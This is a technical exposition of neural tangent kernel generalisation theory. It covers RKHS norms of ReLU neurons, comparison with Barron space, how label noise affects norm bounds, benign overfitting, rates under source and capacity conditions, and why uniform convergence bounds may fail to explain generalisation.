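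‖g‖² ≈ Σ k^(d−4).

The sum is finite for d = 2. For d = 3 it is Σ 1/k, which diverges, and for larger d it diverges faster. The neuron therefore has an infinite norm in three or more dimensions. Adding a bias or more layers does not make the norm finite, because neither changes the decay rate at even frequencies.

We can approximate the neuron by dropping all frequencies above some M. The root mean square error is then of order M^(−3/2), and the squared norm of the approximation is of order M^(d−3). With d = 10, halving the error multiplies the squared norm by about 25.

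### Comparison with Barron space

A small network can learn this target easily by using a single neuron, but the RKHS norm penalises concentrating the weight on one neuron. If a function is the average of pᵣ·max(0, wᵣ·x) over m neurons with weight vectors of length 1, and only one neuron contributes, with pᵣ = m, then the average of |pᵣ| is 1 but the average of pᵣ² is m, which grows without limit as the network widens. *Breaking the Curse of Dimensionality with Convex Neural Networks* (Bach, 2014) compares the spaces that these two averages define. A single neuron belongs to the space based on |pᵣ| but in general not to the one based on pᵣ², which is the RKHS for training the output weights alone. The calculation above shows that training the hidden layer as well, in the kernel regime, makes the norm finite only for d = 2.

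The average of |pᵣ| is close to the path norm, which averages the product of each neuron's output weight and the size of its input weights. Barron space contains the functions that two-layer networks of any width can approximate with a bounded path norm. Liu, Dadi and Cevher (2024), in *Learning with Norm Constrained, Over-parameterized, Two-layer Neural Networks*, compared how many samples kernel methods and two-layer networks need to learn these functions. The worst-case excess error of any kernel method falls no faster than n^(−1/d). For two-layer networks trained with a penalty on the path norm, they prove a rate of n^(−(d+2)/(2d+2)). With d = 10, halving the error takes at least about 1,000 times as many samples with a kernel and about 3.6 times as many with the penalised network.

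However, finding the network that minimises the penalised error is NP-hard in general, so the better rate applies to a network that training may not find.

For d ≥ 3, neither the NTK's RKHS nor Barron space contains the other. Every function in Barron space has a bounded slope, because each neuron does, whereas the RKHS contains functions of unbounded slope. Bietti and Mairal also point out that, for the hardest functions of bounded slope, the NTK has a better approximation rate than the one Bach proved for ReLU networks of this kind. The kernel suits functions that vary smoothly in many directions, while Barron space also includes functions with a few sharp bends.

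### Images and text

For CIFAR-10 images, which have 3,072 coordinates, a finite norm on the full sphere would require 1,536 derivatives. That figure is a poor guide to real images, partly because the power law describes a fixed dimension and very high frequencies. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) point out in *Optimal Rates of Kernel Ridge Regression under Source Condition in Large Dimensions* that the power law fails when d grows with n. They cite a result of Ghorbani and colleagues that, when inputs are spread uniformly over the sphere and γ is not a whole number, kernel regression with about d^γ samples can learn only polynomials of degree below γ. For 50,000 MNIST images with 784 pixels, γ is about 1.6, so kernel regression could learn only linear functions if the images were spread this way. An accuracy of 98.5% is well beyond what a linear function of the pixels achieves, so MNIST images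 cannot resemble uniformly spread points.

The usual explanation is that real images lie near a set of much lower dimension. In the simplest case, all inputs lie in an s-dimensional subspace. The kernel depends only on x·x′, so on those inputs it equals the s-dimensional kernel, and its eigenvalues fall as k^(−s). A single ReLU neuron has a finite norm when the inputs lie in a plane, even if each input has 3,072 coordinates.

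Basri and colleagues tested a related prediction, that the number of training steps needed to fit a wave is proportional to 1/μₖ. They placed a circle at a random angle in a 30-dimensional space and trained a residual network (one whose connections skip layers) with ten hidden layers of 256 neurons. The number of steps grew as k^2.11, close to the predicted k². For an ordinary sphere in the same space, it grew as k^3.13, close to the predicted k³, so the exponent depended on the dimension of the data rather than that of the surrounding space.

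Images do not lie in a flat subspace, however, and the theorem of Li and colleagues assumes that the data have a density in the full space. On a curved set, the kernel depends on the distance between inputs in the same way near x = x′. This suggests a similar decay, but these theorems do not prove it.

The most direct evidence about real labels is still Arora and colleagues' finding that the true labels on MNIST and CIFAR-10 lie mostly along the top eigenvectors of H∞. This finding cannot show that the target has a finite norm, because they used a single sample size and the norm is finite only if yᵀK⁻¹y levels off as the sample grows.

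Bietti and Bach found that the kernel for training only the last layer, whose RKHS is smaller and contains smoother functions, scored 98.60% to 98.67% on MNIST, slightly above the NTK. They suggest that the labels may be a smooth function of the image, which favours a kernel with faster decay. For convolutional networks, Bietti and Mairal proved that slightly shifting or distorting an image changes the output of a function in the NTK's RKHS by at most the function's norm times a quantity that goes to zero with the size of the distortion. On handwritten digits, however, small distortions moved the NTK's gradient vectors further, relative to their length, than they moved the corresponding vectors for training only the last layer.

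All of these tests used images, tabular data or synthetic inputs, so whether labels align with the kernel's leading eigenvectors has to be measured separately for text.

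## What happens when labels are noisy or the target's norm is infinite?

The sample sizes derived so far assume that every label is the exact value of a target with finite norm. Real labels contain errors, and in three or more dimensions even a single ReLU neuron has infinite norm under the NTK. Random label errors keep the leading term of Arora and co-authors' bound from going to zero, while a moderately rough target only makes that term fall more slowly.

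### Noise puts a floor under the bound

Suppose that yᵢ = g(xᵢ) + εᵢ, where the errors εᵢ are independent and have mean zero and variance σ² whatever the inputs. Write g also for the vector of target values on the training inputs. Averaging the label norm over the noise removes the cross terms and leaves

E[yᵀK⁻¹y] = gᵀK⁻¹g + σ² Σᵢ 1/λᵢ,

where λ₁, …, λₙ are the eigenvalues of K. As with coin-toss labels, the sum of reciprocals is at least 2n for H∞, and it is larger unless all the eigenvalues are equal. The noise therefore adds at least 2σ²n. The target's share never exceeds ‖g‖², but the noise's share grows in proportion to n, so the leading term √(2yᵀK⁻¹y/n) cannot fall below about 2σ however large the sample is.

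Suppose each ±1 label is flipped with probability p. The average label is then 1 − 2p times the true one, and the label's variance is 1 − (1 − 2p)² = 4p(1 − p). The bound's floor is 4√(p(1 − p)), which reaches 1 at p = 6.7%. At or above that flip probability, the bound on the error rate is vacuous at every sample size.

| Labels flipped | Lowest possible error rate | Floor of the leading term |
|---|---|---|
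| 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.13 |
| 1% | 1% | 0.40 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.87 |
| 7% | 7% | 1.02 |
| 50% | 50% | 2 |

We can check the plots published by Arora and colleagues against this floor. They used random labels, which are wrong half the time, so 6.7% flipped labels corresponds to about 13% random ones. The leading term must therefore exceed 1 once about 13% of labels are random, so its close match with the test error can only be in shape, not in value.

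For the five-layer network of Cao and Gu, the eigenvalues of Θ average 3, so √(yᵀΘ⁻¹y/n) is at least 2√(p(1 − p)/3), or 0.58 when half the labels are flipped. The values above 1 that they found there are consistent with this minimum, because the eigenvalues are far from equal. Their bound multiplies this quantity by at least 23 for 10,000 examples, so when computed with the actual labels it becomes vacuous once about one label in 700 is wrong. The minimisation over ỹ in their corollary may relax this somewhat.

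The noise's share can also be well above the floor. For two inputs with x·x′ = 0.9, it is 9.9σ², while the floor is 4σ². For a large sample spread uniformly over the sphere, λᵢ is close to nμᵢ, and the kernel's eigenvalues μᵢ fall as i^(−d/(d−1)). Summing the reciprocals 1/λᵢ suggests that the noise's share grows as σ²n^(d/(d−1)), so the leading term rises slowly, as σn^(1/(2d−2)). With d = 10, a thousand times as many examples raise the leading term by about half.

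The problem is much worse for smoother kernels, such as the Gaussian. Belkin, Ma and Mandal proved in 2018 that, with these kernels, any function that fits noisy labels must have a norm that grows exponentially in n^(1/d). In the same paper, kernel classifiers that fitted noisy training labels almost exactly still predicted well on test data. They concluded that the norm bounds then available could not explain why such classifiers generalise.

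### Does fitting the noise ruin the predictions?

A floor in the bound does not prove that the error has a floor. The simplest method that fits noisy labels exactly copies the label of the nearest training input. On a dense sample, its prediction disagrees with a new noisy label only if exactly one of the two labels was flipped, which has probability 2p(1 − p), where p is the probability that a label is flipped. With 1% of labels flipped, the method's error rate is about 2%, close to the unavoidable 1%, while the leading term of the bound is at least 0.40.

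In a fixed dimension, kernel methods that fit noisy labels exactly usually generalise poorly. Li, Zhang and Lin proved in *Kernel interpolation generalizes poorly* that, for any ε > 0, the mean squared distance between the minimum-norm interpolant and the target is at least cσ²n^(−ε) with high probability once n is large enough. Here c is a constant, σ² is the noise variance and n is the number of training examples. The error therefore cannot fall even as fast as n^(−0.01), a rate at which halving it would take 2¹⁰⁰ times as many examples.

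The theorem needs noise of variance at least σ² at almost every input, a kernel that meets a mild continuity condition, eigenvalues that fall as a power of i, and a technical condition that stops the eigenfunctions from being too concentrated. The ReLU NTK meets these conditions for uniform inputs on the sphere. Earlier proofs covered the Laplace kernel in odd dimensions, kernels of a limited range of smoothness, and periodic kernels with inputs on a regular grid, but not the NTK. Li and colleagues note that the theorem does not prove that the error stays above a fixed positive level, because how large n has to be depends on ε.

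Interpolation with the two-layer kernel behaves differently when the dimension grows with the sample size. Uniformly spread inputs in high dimension are almost orthogonal, with t = x·x′ of order 1/√d. Every term after the first in the series t/4 + t²/(2π) + … is then tiny for two different inputs, but for x = x′ these terms add up to 1/4. If n is well above d but well below d², the kernel matrix is therefore close to a quarter of the matrix of inner products xᵢ·xⱼ plus a quarter of the identity. Interpolating with this matrix amounts to fitting a linear function with a penalty on its size, then adding a narrow spike at each training input so that the result matches the label there.

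The spikes fit the noise, and a new input almost never lands near one. A rough calculation gives the cost for a linear target:

- The linear fit has d coefficients, so the noise adds about σ²d/n to its squared error.
- The spikes add about 0.8σ²n/d² on new inputs.

With d = 1,000 and n = 30,000, the two amounts are about 3% and 2% of σ². Fitting the noise exactly then does almost no harm, which researchers call benign overfitting. The leading term of the bound is still near 2.8σ, because almost all the eigenvalues are close to 1/4 and the noise therefore adds about 4σ²n to the label norm.

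Both amounts are small only while n is well above d and well below d². As n approaches d², the kernel starts to fit quadratic functions, which have about d²/2 coefficients, and the noise increases the error again. This agrees with a result cited in Zhang and colleagues' study of ridge regression in large dimensions: when n grows as a power of d, the known upper bound on the interpolant's error goes to zero if and only if the power is not a whole number.

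In *Benign Overfitting for Regression with Trained Two-Layer ReLU Networks*, Park, Blöbaum and Kasiviswanathan (2024) make a stronger claim, about trained networks of finite width. They assume that the inputs are uniform on the sphere and that the target and the noise are bounded but otherwise arbitrary. For any ε, if n, d and the width are all large enough, there is a training time at which the squared error on the noisy training labels and the squared distance to the target are both at most ε. They say d needs to grow only logarithmically.

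The training time makes it hard to accept this result for every target. Under gradient flow (gradient descent with infinitely small steps) on the average squared error, the squared noise along the i-th eigenvector shrinks as exp(−4λᵢT/n) in the kernel regime. The eigenvalues average 1/2, so the mean of these factors over all directions is at least exp(−2T/n), and fitting the noise to within ε takes a time of at least (n/2)·log(σ²/ε). Park and colleagues state that a time of order d·log(1/ε) is sufficient, but this is true only if n is at most of order d. A number of examples proportional to d cannot determine a target such as the sign of βᵀx to arbitrary accuracy, because β itself has d coordinates. It is safer to read the result as showing that benign overfitting can occur for some targets.

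### Leaving the noise unfitted

The usual remedy is to stop fitting before the noise gets in. Ridge regression does this with a penalty on the norm. It minimises

(1/n) Σᵢ (yᵢ − f(xᵢ))² + τ‖f‖²

over all functions in the RKHS, where τ > 0 sets the strength of the penalty. Along the i-th eigenvector of K, the solution fits a fraction λᵢ/(λᵢ + nτ) of the labels. Directions with eigenvalues well above nτ are fitted almost fully, and those well below it hardly at all.

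Early stopping has nearly the same effect. After t steps, gradient descent has fitted a fraction 1 − (1 − ηλᵢ)ᵗ of the labels' component along the i-th eigenvector. This fraction is close to 1 when λᵢ is well above 1/(ηt) and close to ηtλᵢ when it is well below. Stopping after t steps therefore corresponds roughly to a ridge penalty with nτ = 1/(ηt).

The two-input example has eigenvalues of 0.885 and 0.115. With a learning rate of 0.1, 20 steps of gradient descent fit 84% of the labels along the first eigenvector and 21% along the second. The matching ridge penalty, nτ = 0.5, fits 64% and 19%. Noise of variance σ² adds 9.9σ² to the squared norm of the full interpolant, but only about 1.2σ² to that of the function reached after 20 steps. However, if the true labels differ between the two inputs, early stopping also leaves most of that difference unfitted.

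This trade-off helps the learner when the target's largest components lie along the top eigenvectors, as they do for the true labels of MNIST and CIFAR-10. Noise is spread evenly over all the eigenvectors, most of which have small eigenvalues on a large sample, so a cut-off removes most of the noise and little of the target.

### Source condition and capacity

The best cut-off depends on how fast the target's coefficients fall and on how many directions lie above the cut-off. Two numbers describe this, and *Optimal Rates for Generalization of Gradient Descent Methods with Deep Neural Networks* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) states both as assumptions in the form used here.

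The source condition measures the smoothness of the target relative to the kernel. A target g = Σᵢ aᵢeᵢ satisfies it with exponent β if

Σᵢ aᵢ²/μᵢ^(2β)

is finite. At β = 1/2 this sum is the squared RKHS norm. A smaller β allows rougher targets, and β = 0 requires only a finite mean square. For the ReLU kernel on the sphere, where the eigenvalue at frequency k falls as k^(−d), the condition amounts to βd square-integrable derivatives.

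The capacity γ measures the size of the function space. The effective dimension, Σᵢ μᵢ/(μᵢ + τ), is roughly the number of eigenfunctions with eigenvalues above τ. The capacity condition requires the effective dimension to grow no faster than τ^(−γ) as τ shrinks, which holds if μᵢ falls as i^(−1/γ). Every kernel with a bounded diagonal satisfies the condition with γ = 1, and a finite-dimensional space satisfies it with γ = 0. For the ReLU kernel on the sphere, γ = (d − 1)/d.

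The squared error of ridge regression then has two main parts. The penalty leaves a fraction τ/(μᵢ + τ) of the i-th component of the target unfitted. For β up to 1, the total squared error from this is at most τ^(2β) times the sum in the source condition. The noise contributes about σ²/n for each fitted direction, or σ²τ^(−γ)/n in all. A smaller penalty reduces the first part and increases the second. They balance when τ is of order n^(−1/(2β+γ)), which gives

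squared error of order n^(−2β/(2β+γ)).

For a target of finite norm on the sphere, the exponent is −d/(2d − 1), which is −0.53 for d = 10 and approaches −1/2 as d grows. The table lists the rates for d = 10.

| β | Derivatives required | Squared error falls as | Samples needed to halve it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 1.5 | n^(−0.25) | 16 times as many |
| 0.25 | 2.5 | n^(−0.36) | 7.0 times as many |
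| 0.5 | 5 | n^(−0.53) | 3.7 times as many |
| 1 | 10 | n^(−0.69) | 2.7 times as many |

The first row is the limiting case for a single ReLU neuron. Its squared coefficients at frequency k add up to order k^(−4), so the sum in the source condition is finite for every β below 3/(2d). With 2β = 3/d, the formula gives a squared error that falls almost as fast as n^(−3/(d+2)). The kernel can therefore learn the neuron despite its infinite norm, although learning is very slow in ten dimensions.

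Label noise also increases the number of examples needed to reach a given accuracy when the target has finite norm. With exact labels, the bound on the absolute error falls as n^(−1/2), so four times as many examples halve it. With noisy labels and d = 10, halving the root mean square error takes about 14 times as many examples.

The norm still matters. If we keep track of ‖g‖ and σ in the balance at β = 1/2, the number of samples needed for a squared error of E is of order

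σ²‖g‖^(2γ)/E^(1+γ).

With noisy labels in ten dimensions, a target with twice the norm needs about 3.5 times as many samples, compared with four times under the bound for exact labels. Noise changes how the sample count depends on the error much more than how it depends on the norm.

Ridge regression cannot benefit from smoothness beyond β = 1, because it leaves a fraction of at least about τ/μ₁ of even the top component unfitted. Gradient descent avoids this limit because the unfitted part of the top component shrinks exponentially with the number of steps. Zhang and colleagues show that when n grows as a power of d, ridge regression already falls short of the optimal rate for some targets with β just above 1/2.

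### Rough targets with exact labels

When the labels are exact but the target's norm is infinite, the label norm in the original bound grows without limit as the sample grows. A scaling argument gives a heuristic estimate of how fast it grows.

A sample of n points can distinguish roughly the first n eigenfunctions, so the label norm should be close to the squared norm of the target cut off after n terms, Σ aᵢ²/μᵢ over i up to n. We can write each term as (aᵢ²/μᵢ^(2β)) · μᵢ^(2β−1). The first factors have a finite sum. For β < 1/2, the second factor is largest at i = n, where it is of order n^((1−2β)/γ). The label norm should therefore grow no faster than

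n^((1−2β)/γ).

The components beyond the first n behave on the sample somewhat like noise with variance of order n^(−2β/γ). By the earlier calculation, such noise adds n^(1/γ) times its variance to the label norm, and this addition is the same power of n.

The leading term of the bound goes to zero if the label norm grows more slowly than n, which happens when 2β + γ > 1. A ReLU neuron meets this condition in every dimension, because 2β + γ can be as close as we like to 1 + 2/d. But the leading term falls only as n^(−1/(d−1)), so halving it in ten dimensions takes 512 times as many examples.

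Independent noise corresponds to β = 0. Since γ is below 1 on the sphere, the condition fails and the leading term rises, as calculated earlier. The original bound is therefore still useful for some rough targets, but not for labels with independent noise.

### Optimal rates for two-layer networks

The rate n^(−2β/(2β+γ)) was first proved for kernel methods. Extending it to neural networks takes more than showing that a wide network stays close to its linearisation on the training inputs, because the rate concerns error on new inputs. Nitanda and Suzuki (2020) first proved it for networks in *Optimal Rates for Averaged Stochastic Gradient Descent under Neural Tangent Kernel Regime*.

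They train both layers of a two-layer network with a smooth activation function on the squared loss, using each example once. A penalty pulls the parameters towards their initial values. In the kernel regime the distance the parameters travel is the RKHS norm of the function they add, so training with this penalty is a form of ridge regression. The final network uses the average of all parameter vectors visited during training. For β between 1/2 and 1, its expected squared error is of order n^(−2β/(2β+γ)) times one plus the sum in the source condition. At β = 1/2 that sum is the squared RKHS norm of the target, so the error bound again grows with the norm.

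No method has a faster worst-case rate over the class of problems with a given β and γ. The proof does not use the smallest eigenvalue of the kernel matrix, which shrinks to zero as the sample grows. For a smooth approximation to the ReLU and inputs distributed uniformly on the sphere, the exponent at β = 1/2 is −d/(2d − 1).

Nitanda and Suzuki also argue that the shrinking eigenvalue makes earlier convergence rates, such as that of Arora and colleagues, slower than n^(−1/2) in general. This is correct for noisy labels, because small eigenvalues increase the norm needed to fit the noise. It is not correct for exact labels from a target of finite norm, because the label norm then stays below ‖g‖² and the smallest eigenvalue appears only inside a logarithm.

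In their experiment, they drew inputs uniformly from a circle and made each target by averaging leading eigenfunctions of one of three kernels: the kernel for training only the input layer, the kernel for training only the output layer, and their sum. Each target had its smallest norm under the kernel it came from and a comparably small norm under the sum. Over ten runs, test error fell faster when they trained either the matching layer or both layers than when they trained only the other layer, as the norms predicted.

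Yang and Li (2024), in *Gradient Descent Finds Over-Parameterized Neural Networks with Sharp Generalization for Nonparametric Regression*, replaced the penalty with early stopping. They train the first layer of a ReLU network by full-batch gradient descent on noisy labels from a target of finite norm. Their rate is the square of a critical radius εₙ, the smallest ε that satisfies

σ√( (1/n) Σᵢ min(μᵢ, ε²) ) ≤ ε².

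The left-hand side bounds how strongly a function of bounded norm and root mean square size ε can correlate with the noise. Below the critical radius, the sample is not enough to distinguish the target from a nearby function that fits some of the noise. If the eigenvalues fall as i^(−1/γ), solving for ε² gives a rate of order (σ²/n)^(1/(1+γ)), which is optimal for β = 1/2.

Training has to stop after about 1/εₙ² steps. With d = 10, 10,000 examples and all constants set to 1, that is about 130 steps, by which time the network has fitted about 80 of the 10,000 directions. The theorem of Arora and colleagues requires training until almost everything is fitted. An earlier bound for early stopping, which Yang and Li list for comparison, applies to targets of bounded slope and includes a term equal to the noise variance that does not shrink as the sample grows.

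Yang and Li's result requires bounded inputs but no particular distribution. If the first layer has a trained bias and the inputs have a suitable density on a d-dimensional region, the rate is n^(−(d+1)/(2d+1)). This is slightly slower than n^(−d/(2d−1)), although they describe it as slightly sharper. For d = 10, the exponents are −11/21 ≈ −0.524 and −10/19 ≈ −0.526.

In *Preconditioned Gradient Descent Finds Over-Parameterized Neural Networks with Sharp Generalization*, Yang (2024) proved a rate of n^(−2d/(3d−1)) for smoother targets (β = 1) and uniform inputs on the sphere. The method multiplies each gradient by a matrix computed from extra random inputs, which replaces the kernel with one whose eigenvalues are the squares μᵢ². The general formula gives the same rate for both kernels, because a target with β = 1 under the old kernel has β = 1/2 under the new one, and the capacity halves.

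Yang presents this as the first proof of the faster rate for a trained network. However, setting β = 1 in Nitanda and Suzuki's result for smooth approximations to the ReLU gives exactly n^(−2d/(3d−1)), without the extra matrix. Yang's theorem is new in that it covers networks that use the ReLU itself and are trained without a penalty.

Later work also covers targets of infinite norm. Zhou and colleagues cite a result for two-layer networks with smooth activations, trained by ordinary gradient descent, that holds for any β > 0 with 2β + γ > 1, and they extend it to deep ReLU networks. The condition is the same as in the scaling argument for exact labels, and here it keeps the stopping time, of order n^(1/(2β+γ)), below n.

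### The function the network starts with

All these theorems for two-layer networks with noisy labels assume that the network's output is zero before training. With ordinary random initial weights, the output is a random function f₀. In the kernel regime, the trained network equals f₀ plus a kernel fit to the remaining labels, yᵢ − f₀(xᵢ). Training therefore has to learn g − f₀, which is hard to learn with the kernel if f₀ is rough, even when g is simple.

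For a wide ReLU network, f₀ is a sum of many random neurons. Its covariance is the kernel for training only the output weights, so its squared coefficients at frequency k add up to order k^(−4), as they do for a single neuron. The source condition again holds only for β below 3/(2d).

For uniform inputs on the sphere, the rate formula then gives a squared error of order n^(−3/(d+2)), even if the target itself has a finite norm. In three dimensions this equals the rate for a finite-norm target without a random starting function, and in higher dimensions it is slower. With d = 10 and 10,000 examples, the rate is n^(−1/4) = 0.1 with the random starting function and n^(−10/19) ≈ 0.008 without it, ignoring constants. Part of the final error thus comes from the random starting function.

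The standard way to avoid this is to start the neurons in pairs with the same input weights and opposite output weights, so that their outputs cancel. Their gradients do not cancel, because they belong to separate parameters, and the limiting kernel is unchanged. Nitanda and Suzuki, Yang and Li, and Zhou and colleagues all start their networks this way. Nitanda and Suzuki say they do so for theoretical simplicity, since adding an error term would allow a nonzero start. The calculation above suggests that in high dimension this term can be larger than everything else in the bound.

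Arora and colleagues shrink f₀ instead of cancelling it, by initialising the first-layer weights at a small scale κ. This leaves the kernel H∞ unchanged, because whether a neuron is active depends only on the direction of its weights. But under their conditions on κ and the width, making f₀ negligible this way multiplies the required width by at least n², while pairing the neurons only doubles it.

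## How close do the bounds come to the real test error?

When the labels are exact and the target has a finite norm, the norm bound falls as 1/√n, but at any given sample size it may still be far above the network's error. Generalisation bounds are rarely below 1 on real data, according to *Generalization Theory for Deep Learning*, a set of University of Washington lecture slides that covers the kernel bound. Some users want a bound close to the test error, while others only need the dataset or kernel with the smaller bound to also have the smaller error. A bound can fail at one of these tasks and succeed at the other.

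### The average error on one target

The norm bound has to hold even for functions that training would never choose with the given labels, although the learner has to learn only one target. Bordelon, Canatar and Pehlevan (2020), in *Spectrum Dependent Learning Curves in Kernel Regression and Wide Neural Networks*, instead calculated the average error of kernel regression on a given target over random training samples. Simon, Dickens and colleagues (2021), in *The Eigenlearning Framework*, derived equivalent formulas more simply.

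As before, let μᵢ be the kernel's eigenvalues and aᵢ the target's coefficients along the eigenfunctions. The weight vector of the minimum-norm interpolant is the projection of the target's weight vector onto the span of the n gradient vectors. A projection onto n dimensions has trace n, so the fractions of the eigenfunctions that interpolation recovers must add up to n, whatever the kernel. Simon and colleagues proved this exactly. To find how the total divides, they assume that the eigenfunctions' values at random inputs behave like independent Gaussian numbers. The fraction recovered of the i-th eigenfunction is then

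qᵢ = μᵢ/(μᵢ + κ), where κ solves Σᵢ qᵢ = n.

This κ is a threshold that falls as n grows (it is unrelated to the scale κ of the initial weights). Kernel regression learns eigenfunctions with eigenvalues well above κ almost fully and those well below it hardly at all.

On average, the interpolant misses a part (1 − qᵢ)aᵢ of each component. It also varies from sample to sample, because it mistakes the noise and the components it cannot learn for ones that it can. With label noise of variance σ², the expected squared error on new, equally noisy labels is

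c · (Σᵢ (1 − qᵢ)²aᵢ² + σ²), where c = n/(n − Σᵢ qᵢ²).

The projection also gives an estimate of the label norm. The target's squared weight along the i-th eigenfunction is aᵢ²/μᵢ, and the projection keeps a share qᵢ of it. Adding the contribution of the noise, we get

yᵀK⁻¹y ≈ Σᵢ aᵢ²/(μᵢ + κ) + σ²/κ.

The formula for the error is not a bound. It describes the typical sample, and the Gaussian assumption makes it an approximation.

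### An example with two sizes of eigenvalue

Suppose a kernel has 10 eigenfunctions with eigenvalue 0.025 and 100,000 with eigenvalue 0.0000025. The eigenvalues add up to 1/2, as they do for H∞. The target is one of the first ten eigenfunctions, with a mean square of 1, and the labels are exact.

For n = 1,000, the threshold is κ = 0.00025. The ten large eigenvalues are 100 times κ, so the interpolant recovers 100/101 of each of their eigenfunctions. The 100,000 small eigenvalues are a hundredth of κ, so it recovers 1/101 of each of theirs. These fractions sum to (10 × 100 + 100,000)/101 = 1,000, which equals n as required. The factor c is 1.02, so the squared error is 1.02/101², or about 0.0001, and the root mean square error is about 0.01.

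The target's squared norm is 1/0.025 = 40, and the estimate of the label norm is 39.6, so the leading term of the bound, √(2yᵀK⁻¹y/n), is 0.28. The mean absolute error cannot exceed the root mean square error, so the bound is at least 28 times the actual mean absolute error.

| Samples | Predicted root mean square error | Leading term of the bound | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.103 | 0.85 | 8 |
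| 1,000 | 0.0100 | 0.28 | 28 |
| 10,000 | 0.00095 | 0.089 | 94 |

The error falls roughly as 1/n and the bound as 1/√n, so more data makes the bound looser relative to the error.

If the target is instead one of the 100,000 eigenfunctions with small eigenvalues, the predicted squared error at n = 1,000 is 1.0, no better than always predicting zero. The bound's leading term is 2.8, which makes the bound vacuous. It is below 1 for the target that the kernel can learn, so the bound ranks the two targets correctly, even though its value for the easy one is far off.

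### How well the average-case formulas match experiments

Bordelon and colleagues compared their formula with kernel regression using the NTK and with trained networks. On inputs spread uniformly over a sphere, they trained a two-layer network with 10,000 hidden neurons and a four-layer network with 500 neurons per hidden layer. The measured test errors lay on the predicted curves. Learning came in stages, as the theory predicts in high dimensions. The kernel learns the components of frequency k once the number of training examples reaches about dᵏ/k!, where d is the input dimension. With d = 30, it needs about 30 examples for the linear part of the target, 450 for frequency 2 and 4,500 for frequency 3. The formula also matched the errors of a three-layer NTK and of a trained network on 8,000 MNIST images.

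Simon and colleagues used ReLU networks with four hidden layers of 500 neurons and found that their predictions agreed well with experiments on synthetic data and on two-class subsets of MNIST and CIFAR-10. In one experiment they varied the width, and the predictions agreed well even at 20 neurons.

The comparison with the bound is not quite fair, because the formula needs the kernel's eigenvalues and the target's coefficients for the whole distribution. For MNIST, Bordelon and colleagues computed these from all 8,000 images, including those outside the training sample. The bound needs only the training data, and it holds with a stated probability.

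An older formula avoids this difficulty. Generalised cross-validation (GCV), which Craven and Wahba proposed in 1978, estimates the test error from the training data alone. GCV averages the fractions that ridge regression leaves unfitted, nτ/(λᵢ + nτ), over all n eigenvectors of K and divides the training error by the square of the average. As the penalty goes to zero, the estimate becomes

n · yᵀK⁻²y / (tr K⁻¹)².

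The leave-one-out squared error uses the same matrix and labels as the label norm. For two training inputs with x·x′ = 0.9, it is 0.053 if their labels are equal and 3.1 if they are opposite. These are the squares of 0.23 and 1.77, the errors the interpolant makes on one input after fitting only the other.

### On real images, the bound grows with the sample

Wei, Hu and Steinhardt (2022), in *More Than a Toy*, tested GCV and the norm on much larger networks. They took the tangent kernels of residual networks with 18 to 101 layers at fixed weights, most of them pretrained on ImageNet, and ran kernel ridge regression on image datasets with many sample sizes and penalties. Their norm measure was √(‖f‖²/n), where f is the fitted function. With no penalty, this equals √(yᵀK⁻¹y/n), the quantity in the bound. The table gives the correlation of each estimate with the measured test error. It also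 gives the powers of n with which the test error and the norm measure scale when the penalty is tuned.

| Dataset and network | Correlation, GCV | Correlation, norm | Power of n, test error | Power of n, norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST, ResNet-18 (random weights) | 0.996 | −0.58 | −0.17 | +0.12 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 0.999 | −0.64 | −0.16 | +0.04 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-34 | 0.996 | −0.51 | −0.12 | +0.17 |
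| Flowers-102, ResNet-50 | 0.999 | −0.79 | not measured | not measured |
| Food-101, ResNet-101 | 0.979 | −0.48 | −0.10 | +0.19 |

The norm measure correlates negatively with test error on every dataset, when it should correlate positively. The penalty could explain part of this, since an excessive penalty shrinks the norm and worsens the predictions. But Wei and colleagues found that even with no penalty, the norm measure on Fashion-MNIST rose with n while the test error fell.

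Arora and colleagues used a single sample size, so their experiments could not show whether the label norm levels off as n grows. In Wei and colleagues' experiments it grows faster than n, so they treat the target's norm as effectively infinite. Label errors probably don't explain the growth, since Wei and colleagues cite an estimate that fewer than 1% of CIFAR-10 images are mislabelled. More likely, the components that the kernel cannot yet learn act like noise, as they do for rough targets in general. Each adds about aᵢ²/κ to the label norm, and this contribution grows faster than n because κ falls faster than 1/n in the power laws that Wei and colleagues fitted.

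For the random ResNet-18 on Fashion-MNIST, the fitted exponents imply that using ten times as many images multiplies the bound's leading term by about 1.7, while the measured squared error falls by about a third. The label norm can therefore mislead about the effect of more data, even when it correctly indicates which of two labellings is harder, as in Arora and colleagues' experiments.

### Can any uniform bound do better?

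The norm bound relies on uniform convergence, which means it limits the gap between training and test error for all functions in a class at once. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, argue that the method itself is at fault. They first trained fully connected networks of depth 5 and width 1,024 on MNIST, using SGD on one example at a time. The test error fell as n^(−0.43). The distance of the weights from their initial values grew at least as fast as n^0.4, and two published bounds that depend on that distance grew as n^0.68. The bounds scaled better with n when the batches were larger.

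They then constructed a linear classifier for which they could prove the failure. Each input has two parts. The first has length 2/√n and points in opposite directions for the two classes. The second is Gaussian noise in D dimensions with an average squared length of 32, where D is much larger than n. The weights start at zero, and training adds y·x for each example.

The signal part of the weights contributes 4 to the margin on any example. The noise part contributes about 32 on a training example, whose noise the classifier has stored, and almost nothing on a new one. The classifier therefore labels almost all new examples correctly. But its weights have moved a distance of about 6√n, and at a margin of 36 the Rademacher bound for a ball of that radius is about 1.9 at every sample size.

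Restricting the class to the classifiers that training actually produces does not help. Reversing the sign of every noise vector in the training set gives a dataset that is exactly as probable, because the Gaussian distribution is symmetric. On this reversed dataset, the classifier's margin is 4 − 32 = −28, so it gets every example wrong, although its true error is close to zero. A uniform bound may fail on a small fraction of datasets, but on all the others it must hold for every classifier in the class. However that fraction is chosen, the others include some dataset and its reversed copy, so the bound on the gap must be close to 1.

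The failure also occurred in a trained network. Nagarajan and Kolter trained a two-layer ReLU network with 100,000 hidden neurons to separate two spheres of radius 1 and 1.1 in 1,000 dimensions. The test error fell as n^(−0.5), but when they moved each training point to the other sphere and gave it the other label, the network misclassified all of them.

In the linear example, the signal weakens as n grows, so a function that outputs the labels must have a norm of √n/2, and any bound proportional to ‖g‖/√n stays constant. If the target is fixed with finite norm and the labels are exact, such a bound still goes to zero. Nagarajan and Kolter note that their theorem covers only two-sided bounds, which limit the gap in both directions, and that uniform convergence may still work with explicit regularisation such as weight decay.

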